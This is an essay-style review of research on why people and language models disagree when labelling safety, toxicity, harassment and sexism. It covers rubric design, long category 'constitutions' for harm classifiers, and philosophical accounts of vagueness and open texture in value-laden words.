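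Many disagreements will involve both missing context and values. Oesterling and colleagues mention a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether annotators should allow quotation for educational purposes. Most annotators would probably accept an exception for a history lesson once someone pointed out the gap, but they might then disagree about whether a stand-up routine on the history of slurs is educational. The same sentence in a policy can contain both an oversight that everyone is happy to correct and a dispute that no correction will settle to everyone's satisfaction, so it is hard to measure how much disagreement comes only from ambiguity.

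### Agreeing about the qualities but not the winner

Ana and Ben gave each of two hotels the same scores for privacy and atmosphere, but they preferred different hotels because they gave the two qualities different weights. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in people and language models. They separate "perception", how a judge compares two answers on a single quality such as clarity, from "prioritization", how much each quality counts towards the overall choice.

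Seven people each compared pairs of answers to 23 prompts. The researchers had picked 21 of these prompts because language models disagreed about which answer was better. On those 21, the people agreed on the better answer in 57.6% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When asked instead which answer had more of a particular quality, they agreed in 92.8% of comparisons.

This is what we would expect if people saw the same things but cared about them differently. However, the researchers chose cases where the differences between answers were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three qualities in each, so the 92.8% figure would probably be lower for ordinary answers and a longer list of qualities. The raters also chose an overall winner before judging the qualities, which may have influenced those judgments. Cao and colleagues claim only that the pattern occurs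 among people, and do not estimate how common it is.

They have far more data on models. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 qualities, presenting each pair in both orders. They kept a model's judgment of a quality only if it was the same in both orders, and left two models out of the main analysis because they mostly picked whichever answer came second. When two of the remaining 19 models chose different winners, the two still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities that both judged consistently. For example, 11 models preferred one home workout plan and eight preferred the other. All 19 found the first plan more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent answer all found the second more insightful.

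The researchers then estimated each model's priorities from its choices. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers answer A is

σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d is 1 if A has more of that quality, −1 if the other answer has more, and 0 if the model gave no consistent judgment. Each w is the weight of a quality, b is a constant, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Each model's weights were much the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but the correlation between two models' weights averaged only 0.61. For example, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, weighted following instructions above correctness.

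The models disagreed about more than priorities, though. When two models chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, and 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer. These are largely questions of fact, so at least one of the models must often have been wrong.

The main result also depends on discarding inconsistent judgments. When the researchers used a single reading of each quality, the models agreed on qualities no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7%). When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as an answer, agreement beyond chance was lower for qualities than for winners. Models that disagree about the winner therefore tend to agree about differences that both judge to be clear, but they often disagree about whether a clear difference exists.

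Models that chose different winners agreed 94% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but this is limited evidence that safety can be specified. The figure covers only the roughly 6% of cases in which both models judged harmfulness consistently. The models also only ranked two answers, which leaves open where each would put the threshold for "unsafe".

A difference in weights may also come from context, as with Ana's wish for privacy. One person may give detail a high weight because they are picturing a beginner who needs every step, while someone with the same values pictures an expert.

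### Which user does the annotator imagine?

In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how much the imagined user affects safety ratings. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for the person in a profile.

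One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommended eating somewhat less, exercising more and avoiding crash diets. This advice seems fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 on average, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, and between 5.1 and 5.8 for users with low vulnerability. The rater and the scoring method stayed the same, so the two-point drop came from information about the user, not from a change in values. Two human annotators who read the answer without a profile could differ by a similar amount for the same reason, if one pictures the runner and the other pictures the teenager.

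The size of the drop depends on this particular rater. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check its scores against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. But the drop appeared for all three chatbots and both subjects.

Users could only partly solve the problem by saying more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its answer. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores the rater gave when it didn't know who the user was.

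If two annotators receive the same user profile, they no longer have to guess who is asking. But a general-purpose chatbot will answer both the runner and the teenager, so someone has to decide whether "safe" means safe for most of the people who ask or safe for the most vulnerable person who might. More context about either user won't settle that, because the answer depends on whose risk should count for more.

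### Three psychiatrists

The strongest claim that some disagreement is about values comes from a study of experts, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists each scored the same 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, rating them from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

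Their reliability was still poor. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and by the usual guidelines anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was especially high for replies about suicide and self-harm, where ratings were on average 0.598 and 0.566 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were marginally higher, at 0.602. These differences are a fraction of a point, but agreement is especially important on topics where mistakes can be fatal.

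In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies that better measurement can't reconcile, and call part of it "irreducible".

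Their best evidence is the factor for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, worse than chance. A difference in threshold is enough to produce a negative alpha, even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they never agree, while shuffled labels would match about half the time, so alpha is roughly 1 − 1/0.5 = −1.

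Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This looks like a difference over what a chatbot owes its users, but the wording of the scale made it worse. A 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply that sends the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Expert C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer and Expert A on the referral. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately would probably have brought the two experts much closer together, even if they still disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer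 matters.

The researchers' interpretation of the harm scores also conflicts with their own rubric, in which 5 is the safest score. By that rubric, Expert C's high scores mean that C found the replies less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. The researchers take the scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, and use this as evidence of a consistent outlook.

Other clinicians have agreed much better on similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three of the six rated each conversation. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists' ratings taken together. The six all worked for one company, saw whole conversations, received feedback between batches, and used a form with 30 specific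 items. Their rubric had also settled the point that divided Experts A and C, by classing failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Expert C could have applied that rule as reliably as anyone while thinking it far too lenient, so the high alpha doesn't show whether the clinicians shared the values behind the rule.

Three further gaps weaken the claim that the psychiatrists' disagreement is "irreducible". Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their own ratings were. They saw isolated replies with no patient history, and Expert B remarked that rating one meant imagining who would receive it: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Context of this kind changed the scores in the study by Kempermann and colleagues. The psychiatrists also never discussed their ratings with one another, except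 on the practice examples.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped. They argue that there is no correct answer to discover (Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response"), that experts who talk for long enough may simply conform, and that one of them would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

The risk of conformity is real. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, makes the related point that higher agreement can mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences. The other two arguments are weaker. A discussion would help to find out whether anyone would have to give up a philosophy. And even when there is no correct answer, people can change their minds for good reasons. For example, Expert C might stop insisting on a reminder in every reply after learning that the app always shows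 one at the top of the screen.

Researchers can also test for mistakes without a group discussion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled how one sentence bears on another and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether those explanations were valid. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their explanation, and the remaining differences counted as real variation. The psychiatrists could similarly read one another's reasons in private, with the same patient described to all three, and then rate the replies again. If Expert C still gave a 2 where Expert A gave a 4, a difference in values would be a much more likely explanation than it is now.

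## How much disagreement do better prompts and longer definitions remove?

Having three psychiatrists rate every reply twice and read one another's reasons would take a lot of time, so developers usually try rewriting the instructions first. This can help a great deal, but how much depends on who disagrees with whom.

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent for a romantic hotel, by which she mainly means a private one, and it books a room with rose petals on the bed and thin walls. A second agent books a different hotel, so the agents also disagree with each other. A longer prompt explaining that she cares most about privacy could fix both problems. But Ben, who cares most about atmosphere, still wouldn't call a hotel chosen for its privacy romantic. The longer prompt can reduce the agents' disagreement with Ana and with each other, but it doesn't reduce Ben's disagreement with Ana.

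### Between a person and a model

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) looks for words that a model applies differently than people expect. Its method, TED ("thesaurus error detector"), compares a list of words that go together for the model with a list of words that go together for people.

To build the model's list, the researchers asked it for, say, an enthusiastic article about cats. They then calculated which small change to the model's internal representation of the plain request, "write an article about cats", would make that enthusiastic article more likely. For a word w, the direction of this change is

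e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x),

where x is the plain request, o_w is the article the model wrote when the request included w, and p is the probability of that article given the plain request. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which the probability rises fastest as the representation of x changes. The researchers averaged the result over 100 requests for each word. If two words had nearly the same direction, they had nearly the same effect on what the model wrote.

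For the other list, three people judged each pair of words, deciding whether they would expect a request for one quality to bring more of the other. The researchers used only the pairs on which all three agreed. TED flagged a pair when the two words had similar effects on the model but people thought that one shouldn't bring the other.

The researchers then checked the flagged pairs by having the model write on 100 topics, with and without the word in the prompt, and asking GPT-4 to compare the results. When Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, was asked for an "enthusiastic" text, GPT-4 judged the result more "dishonest" than the plain version 97% of the time. When Llama edited its own answers to be "humorous", GPT-4 judged them more "demeaning" every time. When Mistral 7B, another small model, was told to support the "value of freedom", a phrase from the rules that Anthropic publishes for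 its own models, GPT-4 judged its answers more "manipulative" 85% of the time.

These are some of the most striking pairs. For writing tasks with Llama, the average over a random sample of flagged pairs was 79.7%. For pairs that people also found unexpected but that the researchers chose without looking at the model, it was 48.1%, about what a judge would get by guessing. TED was therefore finding something real about the model, but it is less clear that the model differs from a human writer. The researchers compared the model with what people expected of the word, not with what people write, and a copywriter who has to sound enthusiastic about a telescope may exaggerate too.

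A user who knows about such a side effect can often avoid it. Jones and colleagues suggest asking for "energetic" instead of "enthusiastic", or training the model on texts that are both enthusiastic and honest. But the method works only if people already agree on what a word should do. If one person expects a "witty" speech to include jokes at the guests' expense and another doesn't, the comparison excludes that case, and no change to the model could satisfy both people.

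A more obvious remedy is to give the model a definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this on nine language models that labelled online comments as toxic or not. The comments came from five collections, each with its own definition of toxicity and its own human labels. The models first labelled the comments given only the name of the task. The researchers then added definitions, examples or both, and also used software to search for better prompts. These changes corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

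Better prompts also introduced new errors. With the collection's own definition in the prompt, the models changed 11.3% of their labels, but their average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because there were only two possible labels, every change either corrected an error or created one. The net gain of 1.7 percentage points therefore means that the models corrected 6.5% of all labels and made 4.8% wrong.

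The definitions affected how the models labeled comments. When the researchers swapped in a definition from a different collection, narrow definitions made the models label fewer comments toxic, and a broad one written for online games made them label more. The models' reported confidence hardly changed, so a user couldn't have used it to tell that the definition was wrong.

One of the wrong definitions even gave slightly better results than the right ones (82.6% accuracy). That is odd if the people who labelled the comments had followed their own collection's definition closely. Casanova and colleagues mention the possibility that the labels fit some other wording better than the official one. An "error" in this experiment is any departure from the label that people gave, and if those people went by their own idea of toxicity, a model that applied the written definition perfectly would still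 make errors. Some comments were also a single word from a game chat, such as "noob", which may be an insult or a joke between friends. So the two thirds of errors that resisted correction partly reflect stubborn models and partly reflect labels that no definition would reproduce. (Most of the nine models were also well behind the best of 2026.)

### Between one model and another

Much longer definitions have worked better at making models agree with one another. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco's AI security business writes them. The company needs consistent labels to train and test filters that block harmful conversations. For each category of harm, it keeps a document it calls a constitution, which is much more detailed than the general principles AI companies publish under that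 name. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

Under that document, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is threatening, coordinated or sustained. It lists what each of these terms includes and excludes. The rest is worked examples, borderline cases with rulings, and instructions on what to do when in doubt. Raters give two labels, one for what the user was trying to do and one for what appeared in the conversation, so a request for abuse that the chatbot refuses can count as harmful in intent but not in content.

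To improve the documents, the team has several models from different companies label the same conversations. When the labels differ, an AI tool traces the difference to a particular passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The team uses disagreements to find gaps in the definition rather than simply taking a majority vote.

Berlin and Swanda tested the revised documents on real ChatGPT conversations that they hadn't used for the revisions. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long document, they disagreed in 0.4, which is 57 times fewer. That was the largest improvement, and the smallest was for hateful content, where disagreement between Opus and Gemini 3.1 fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

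Part of the improvement may come from models flagging fewer conversations. Two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two of those 1,000, even if they never flag the same one, and the researchers didn't correct for agreement by chance. The long documents narrow the categories by excluding, for example, fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI itself. Under the harassment document, raters should flag a conversation only when every required element is "unambiguously present". In at least one part of the test, only 16 conversations counted as harassment. The narrower categories may still be what the company's customers want.

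Even with the long documents, the three strongest models still differed 191 times. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that most of the cases were truly ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document. In one case, a user asked how people smoke meth. The document treats a question about how people pirate software as a request for information, but meth is more dangerous, and the document doesn't say whether that matters. The researchers had also given each document a caution setting, such as "high" or "moderate", and the models interpreted these words differently too.

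The models' agreement also depends on using the same document. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems, under several definitions of each category. They used definitions published by OpenAI, Meta, the industry group MLCommons and the AEGIS project, along with their own short and long ones. For non-violent crime, switching definitions changed the label on between 20.9% and 58.7% of requests.

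OpenAI's definition covers advice on how to commit "illicit acts". The AEGIS definition covers helping people use regulated substances and lists alcohol among them, so read literally it covers a cocktail recipe. If each organisation expanded its definition to 300 lines, its own labels would probably become very consistent, but the organisations would still disagree wherever their rules differed.

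### Three people and three models with the same document

Four people also labelled the HarmBench requests, using the same long documents as the models. The researchers took three of the four and counted how often their labels for intent differed, and did the same for three models.

| Not unanimous, per 1,000 requests | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
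| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

There were only 392 requests, so the figures for non-violent crime mean that the people disagreed about 118 requests and the models about 33.

Berlin and Swanda think that people can't keep such a long document in mind while they work, so they fall back on intuition. They reviewed the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that people often gave a request only one label when it belonged in several categories. Someone who had filed a request under financial harm, for instance, might not also mark it as non-violent crime. People also reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. Half of them labelled a request for a bomb threat as harassment, although it named no target.

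These are mistakes by the document's standard, and a model that rereads the whole text each time is less likely to make them. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the harassment document is very long and the people were nearly as consistent as the models on harassment.

The rule was short and clear for the largest group of disputed requests, about 100 that resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The document on non-violent crime lists piracy as covered, yet three of the four people didn't flag them. These requests could account for most of the 118 splits. If the three had trouble remembering a long document, they would probably have made different mistakes, but they repeatedly left out the same kind of request.

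The researchers attribute this to a feeling that piracy isn't really crime. If they are right, the three people may have understood the rule and thought it was silly. That would be a disagreement about what deserves the word "crime", and a shorter document or more training wouldn't end it. They may also have believed that copyright belonged in another category, which would fit the habit of giving only one label. The paper reports no interviews with them, and the labels alone can't show which explanation is right. It would have helped to ask them whether the document covers piracy and whether it should. Someone who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would have understood the rule but rejected it.

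The team's experience with harassment shows why it would be worth asking. Its first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Under that version, 26 requests that should have counted as harassment were labelled "not harassment", though all four people had labelled 23 of them as harassment. Most of the 26 asked for made-up, defamatory stories about named politicians. The team later widened the document, and it missed fewer such requests. The team therefore treated the rule as too narrow when people departed from it on defamation, but treated the people as mistaken when they departed from the rule on piracy. Both decisions may be sensible, but the amount of disagreement would not have helped the team make either one.

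### What clearer rules do for people

Other attempts to increase agreement with clearer instructions have had mixed results. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which providing a definition of hate speech didn't improve agreement, and in which more detailed guidelines changed people's labels without necessarily making them better. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items before a newcomer joined who saw stigma far more often than they did. The team had been settling disagreements through discussion and revising its guidelines as it went, but the guidelines apparently still left out some of the understanding that the experienced annotators shared.

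*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The three researchers and 13 language models repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study, all using the same codebooks, or labelling guides. One task was to decide whether a text concerned the domestic politics of a rival country. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.27 among the three researchers. After they wrote a clearer codebook, with rules on what to include and how to handle mixed cases, and labelled the texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

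This is a large improvement from wording alone, though 0.64 is still just short of Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. It is probably also larger than most teams could expect. The three people had written the new rules themselves and were applying them to texts they had already read. And whether a text is about a country's domestic politics is a fairly factual question, so there may have been little for them to disagree about once they had settled on the rules. (The most divisive task of the 14 was to recognise "emotive rhetoric", on which the three agreed slightly less than they would have by chance.)

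Nakamura and colleagues also found that models tend to disagree about the same texts that people do. They measured disagreement among the 13 models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250, about what an 11-to-2 vote would give, for texts that divided them. The other seven studies showed nearly the same pattern.

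Because models are cheap to run, a team can use several of them to screen thousands of texts and have people read only the ones on which the models differ. But this could miss disputes that occur only between people. In the Cisco experiment, 118 requests split the three people and only 33 split the three models, so reviewing only the requests that split the models would have missed at least 85 of the 118 that split the people.

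Nakamura and colleagues accept that some texts will stay ambiguous however good the codebook is. They warn that forcing these into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid, and suggest reporting a range instead. Suppose that out of 100 texts, 30 clearly deserve a "yes", 55 clearly deserve a "no", and 15 could go either way. The share of "yes" texts is then between 30% and 45%. A researcher can publish that range, but a filter has to block or allow each message, so somebody must decide how it should treat the 15 ambiguous ones.

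### Whose decision goes into the definition?

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested how best to collect such decisions. Two experts in mathematics teaching had spent six months writing a codebook of 29 labels for what tutors do in online lessons, meeting every week to discuss cases they disagreed on. The researchers had six models apply the first version of this codebook to 6,595 remarks by tutors, then picked out remarks on which the models disagreed strongly. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained their choices, which took a little under three hours. A language model then used the explanations to rewrite the codebook.

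The researchers tested each version of the codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and comparing their combined labels with the experts' labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts' version after six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

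Three hours of work seems to have been more effective than six months, but the experts put in those three hours after the six months, when each had already spent roughly 300 hours on the project and knew very well what they meant by each label. The experiment shows that a few hours can be enough to get such knowledge into a form that models can use, but not that a newcomer could skip the 300 hours.

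The second row of the table shows what happened when a model rewrote the codebook alone. It had the other models' disagreements and reasons, and it revised every entry, but accuracy didn't improve. He and colleagues suggest that the model could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose. Disagreement between models can show where a codebook needs a decision, but somebody still has to make it. Accuracy here also means agreement with the consensus these two experts reached by talking through their differences, and two other teachers might have reached a different one.

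Experts on a more contested subject start out further apart. For *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*, Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked nine sexism researchers to define the term. One described it as abusive language aimed at people because of their sex or gender. Another included harmful stereotypes and "benevolent sexism", attitudes that seem kind but keep women in traditional roles. A third wrote about how women and men are expected to behave to fit those roles, and a fourth about a system of norms and practices.

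The two definitions seem to disagree about, for example, a man who sincerely tells a colleague that women are naturally better with children. The first seems to exclude his remark because he isn't being abusive, while the second seems to include it. Some of this difference might disappear if the experts talked. Their definitions were short, and the first expert may have been thinking of online abuse, which is what many detection systems look for. The nine experts didn't label a common set of texts, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed in practice.

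Each expert then worked on a longer definition with GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. They chose the best definition it produced and edited it as they liked. Two of the nine left the text as it was, and another five mainly tidied it up, for example by deleting the model's offers of further help. The resulting definitions were about three times as long as the ones the experts had written alone, and much more alike. Most described sexism as some mixture of prejudice, discrimination and stereotyping based on gender.

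Reuver and colleagues gave all these definitions to a newer model, GPT-4o, and had it look for sexism in 2,500 texts. The longer definitions worked much better. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.532 for the experts' own definitions, 0.765 for the model's, and 0.762 for the edited ones.

The experts' definitions may have scored badly because they were too short to guide a model. But the scoring also favors conventional definitions. The labels treated as correct came from five existing collections, one of which defined sexism as prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex, which is almost what GPT-3.5 had written. An expert with an unusual but carefully considered view of sexism would lose points whenever that view differed from the labels.

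The experts were fairly satisfied with the edited definitions. They may have come to agree, or each may have found the wording broad enough to accept. The definitions still use phrases such as "unfair treatment" and "harmful stereotypes", and two people can accept the same definition while disagreeing about whether the remark about women and children is unfair or harmful.

A company could settle that with a ruling. It might expand the definition based on abusive language to 300 lines and include the remark as an example of what doesn't count. Models would then probably label such remarks very consistently, and so might people with enough training. But they would agree because the company had picked one reading of "sexist" and told everyone to use it, whether or not the expert who counts benevolent sexism accepted it.

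## Why do value-laden words resist exact definition?

A company can write 300 lines on what counts as sexist and get models to apply them consistently, but some people will still think the definition is wrong. Philosophers and linguists have several explanations for why no definition satisfies everyone. Some describe problems that affect almost any word, including "heap" and "vehicle", and that careful drafting can partly solve. Others apply only to words that evaluate what they describe.

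### Small steps in risk

Suppose a walk home ends in a robbery one time in a million. That walk is safe. A walk that ends in a robbery two times in a million must be safe too, since one more robbery per million walks seems too small a difference to matter. The same reasoning takes us to three in a million, then four, and after 499,999 steps to the conclusion that a walk is safe if it ends in a robbery half the time.

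Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for "heap", because the original version added grains of wheat one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for such an argument. The cases must lie along a scale that determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ so little that the word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not at the other. The argument also works in reverse, starting from a walk that is clearly unsafe and concluding that no walk is safe.

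An AI agent could make this mistake in practice. Suppose it may choose any route that is only slightly riskier than one its user has already accepted. If each accepted route becomes the standard for the next, the user could end up on a street they would never have agreed to in one step. (The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has a more familiar example, a dieter who doesn't care about the difference that one chocolate will make.)

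An exact cut-off would stop the argument, because one of the small steps would cross it. For example, a walk could count as safe if it ends in a robbery less than once in 50,000 times. But the meaning of "safe" gives no reason to choose one in 50,000 over one in 40,000. Ana would accept a risk of one in 20,000, and Ben would not. Anyone who sets a limit for both of them needs a reason beyond the word's meaning, such as the price of a taxi or the number of children who use the street.

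Philosophers disagree about whether a correct line exists. Epistemicists think "safe" already has an exact boundary, which depends on how everybody uses the word, but that we can't discover where it lies. If they are right, either Ana or Ben is mistaken and nobody can ever tell which, so the boundary's existence doesn't help a developer who has to write a rule.

Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable precise versions, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the acceptable limits for "safe" run from one robbery in 100,000 walks to one in 10,000. A walk with a one-in-a-million risk is safe on every version, and a walk with a one-in-100 risk is unsafe on every version. A walk with a one-in-20,000 risk is safe on some versions and unsafe on others, so neither "the walk is safe" nor "the walk is not safe" is true. Oddly, "the walk is either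 safe or not safe" is still true, because every version puts the walk on one side of its limit or the other.

Vagueness alone would be a manageable problem. Legislators set speed limits and voting ages somewhat arbitrarily, and most people accept that such a line is better than none. If Ana and Ben ranked all streets in the same order and disagreed only about the cutoff, each could state a cutoff once and an agent would need no further information.

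### Adding, multiplying and counting

"Safe" rarely depends on a single dimension. A neighbourhood can be free of robbers but liable to flood. The linguist Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, describes several ways people might combine such dimensions into one judgment. They might add up weighted scores, multiply the scores, or count the dimensions on which the thing does well enough.

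These methods can give different answers. For example, two neighbourhoods might be scored from 0 to 1 for robbery, traffic, fire, air quality and flooding. A score of 1 is safest, 0.5 is good enough, and all five dimensions count equally.

| | Riverside | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 (flooding) | 0.6 on all five |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Dimensions that are good enough | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

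Riverside has the better average, but only Hilltop is safe in every respect. With multiplication, one bad dimension severely lowers Riverside's score. Sassoon therefore thinks multiplication suits a word like "healthy", because someone with a fatal disease isn't healthy, however good their eyesight.

Sassoon argues that "safe" also has a reading based on counting the respects in which something is safe, and that by default it means safe in every respect. Her evidence is that we will call a neighbourhood unsafe once we learn it has some serious danger, even if we don't know which one. We will also call it safe despite some robberies, as long as they are rare enough for it to count as safe from robbery.

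Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, tested how people use "healthy" with four groups of 25 people. They read about Dan, who has perfect results on two medical tests but falls outside the normal range on a third, and Sam, who is only just within the normal range on all three. Dan has the better average. But in the two groups that had to explain their answers, 94% said Sam was healthy, 64% said Dan was not, and only 18% said Dan was healthier than Sam.

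Most of these people seem to have required good results on every test, but more than a third were willing to overlook one bad result. Their answers also depended on which tests the story mentioned, and they said Dan was not healthy more often because of an infection than because of high cholesterol. With and without reasons, about 69% said he was not healthy when the tests were for pneumonia, flu and chickenpox, but only 43% did when they were for blood pressure, cholesterol and sugar. So even for one word, people who could see all the results didn't agree on how to combine them.

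Negative words, unlike positive ones, tend to apply when a thing meets just one of their criteria. One disease is enough to make a person sick, and one serious danger makes a street dangerous. Sassoon tested for this difference by asking people to rate how natural certain phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Healthy except for high blood pressure" makes sense if "healthy" means healthy in every respect, because "except" needs a general claim to limit. "Sick except for normal blood pressure" sounds strange because a person can be sick without being sick in every respect.

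Across 18 pairs of opposites, the positive words tended to require that something qualify in every respect, and the negative ones in only some respect. The pattern was clear for "dangerous", where adding an exception lowered the rating from 5.08 to 2.07, while adding one to "not dangerous" lowered it only from 3.56 to 3.28. It was less clear for "safe", since "safe except for" phrases scored only 3.79, compared with 6.62 for "clean except for". The study didn't include "romantic". The closest word it tested may be "beautiful", which barely showed the pattern, so a missing quality probably doesn't rule out romance the way a gas leak rules out safety.

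Annotators judging chatbot replies for DICES applied an "every respect" rule, under which a "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm made a reply unsafe. Adding a question to such a list can only reduce the number of safe replies. If each of the 16 questions had a 5% chance of a "yes", independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of replies would count as safe. The real questions overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but the number of replies that count as safe still depends on how many questions are asked as well as what they ask.

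Engineers can list a toaster's hazards and set a limit for each because people broadly agree on how a toaster can harm them. For a neighbourhood or a chatbot, which hazards matter depends on context (an unlit staircase matters more to a guest who sees poorly), and somebody has to decide whether hurt feelings count as a hazard, as burns do. Mathematics also limits how several criteria can be combined into one ranking, and these limits become more serious when several people's rankings are involved.

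### Cases nobody thought of

Even a definition with a precise limit for every dimension may fail to settle whether a word applies to something new. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the facts nor people's past use of the word settles whether the word applies.

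Waismann asked whether we would call the cat next door a strange cat or a new kind of animal if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. More accurate rules can remedy vagueness, but no rule can close every gap, because we don't know in advance where the gaps will be.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from what we can find out. We may hesitate to call the giant animal a cat because we don't yet know what it is, or because we know everything about it and the meaning of "cat" still doesn't determine whether the word applies. Only the second kind shows that the word has open texture.

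Shapiro and Roberts quote a more realistic example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so people could use "mother" without wondering which role they meant. Medicine then made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child, and the old use of the word didn't determine which of them was the real mother.

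A definition of "safe" can fail in the same way. People who wrote rules for safe toys could assume that toys harm children by choking, cutting, burning or poisoning them. A doll that holds conversations and becomes the child's closest friend may do none of these things and still worry a parent. New cases also arise for "romantic", such as an evening that a couple on different continents spend at the same virtual restaurant.

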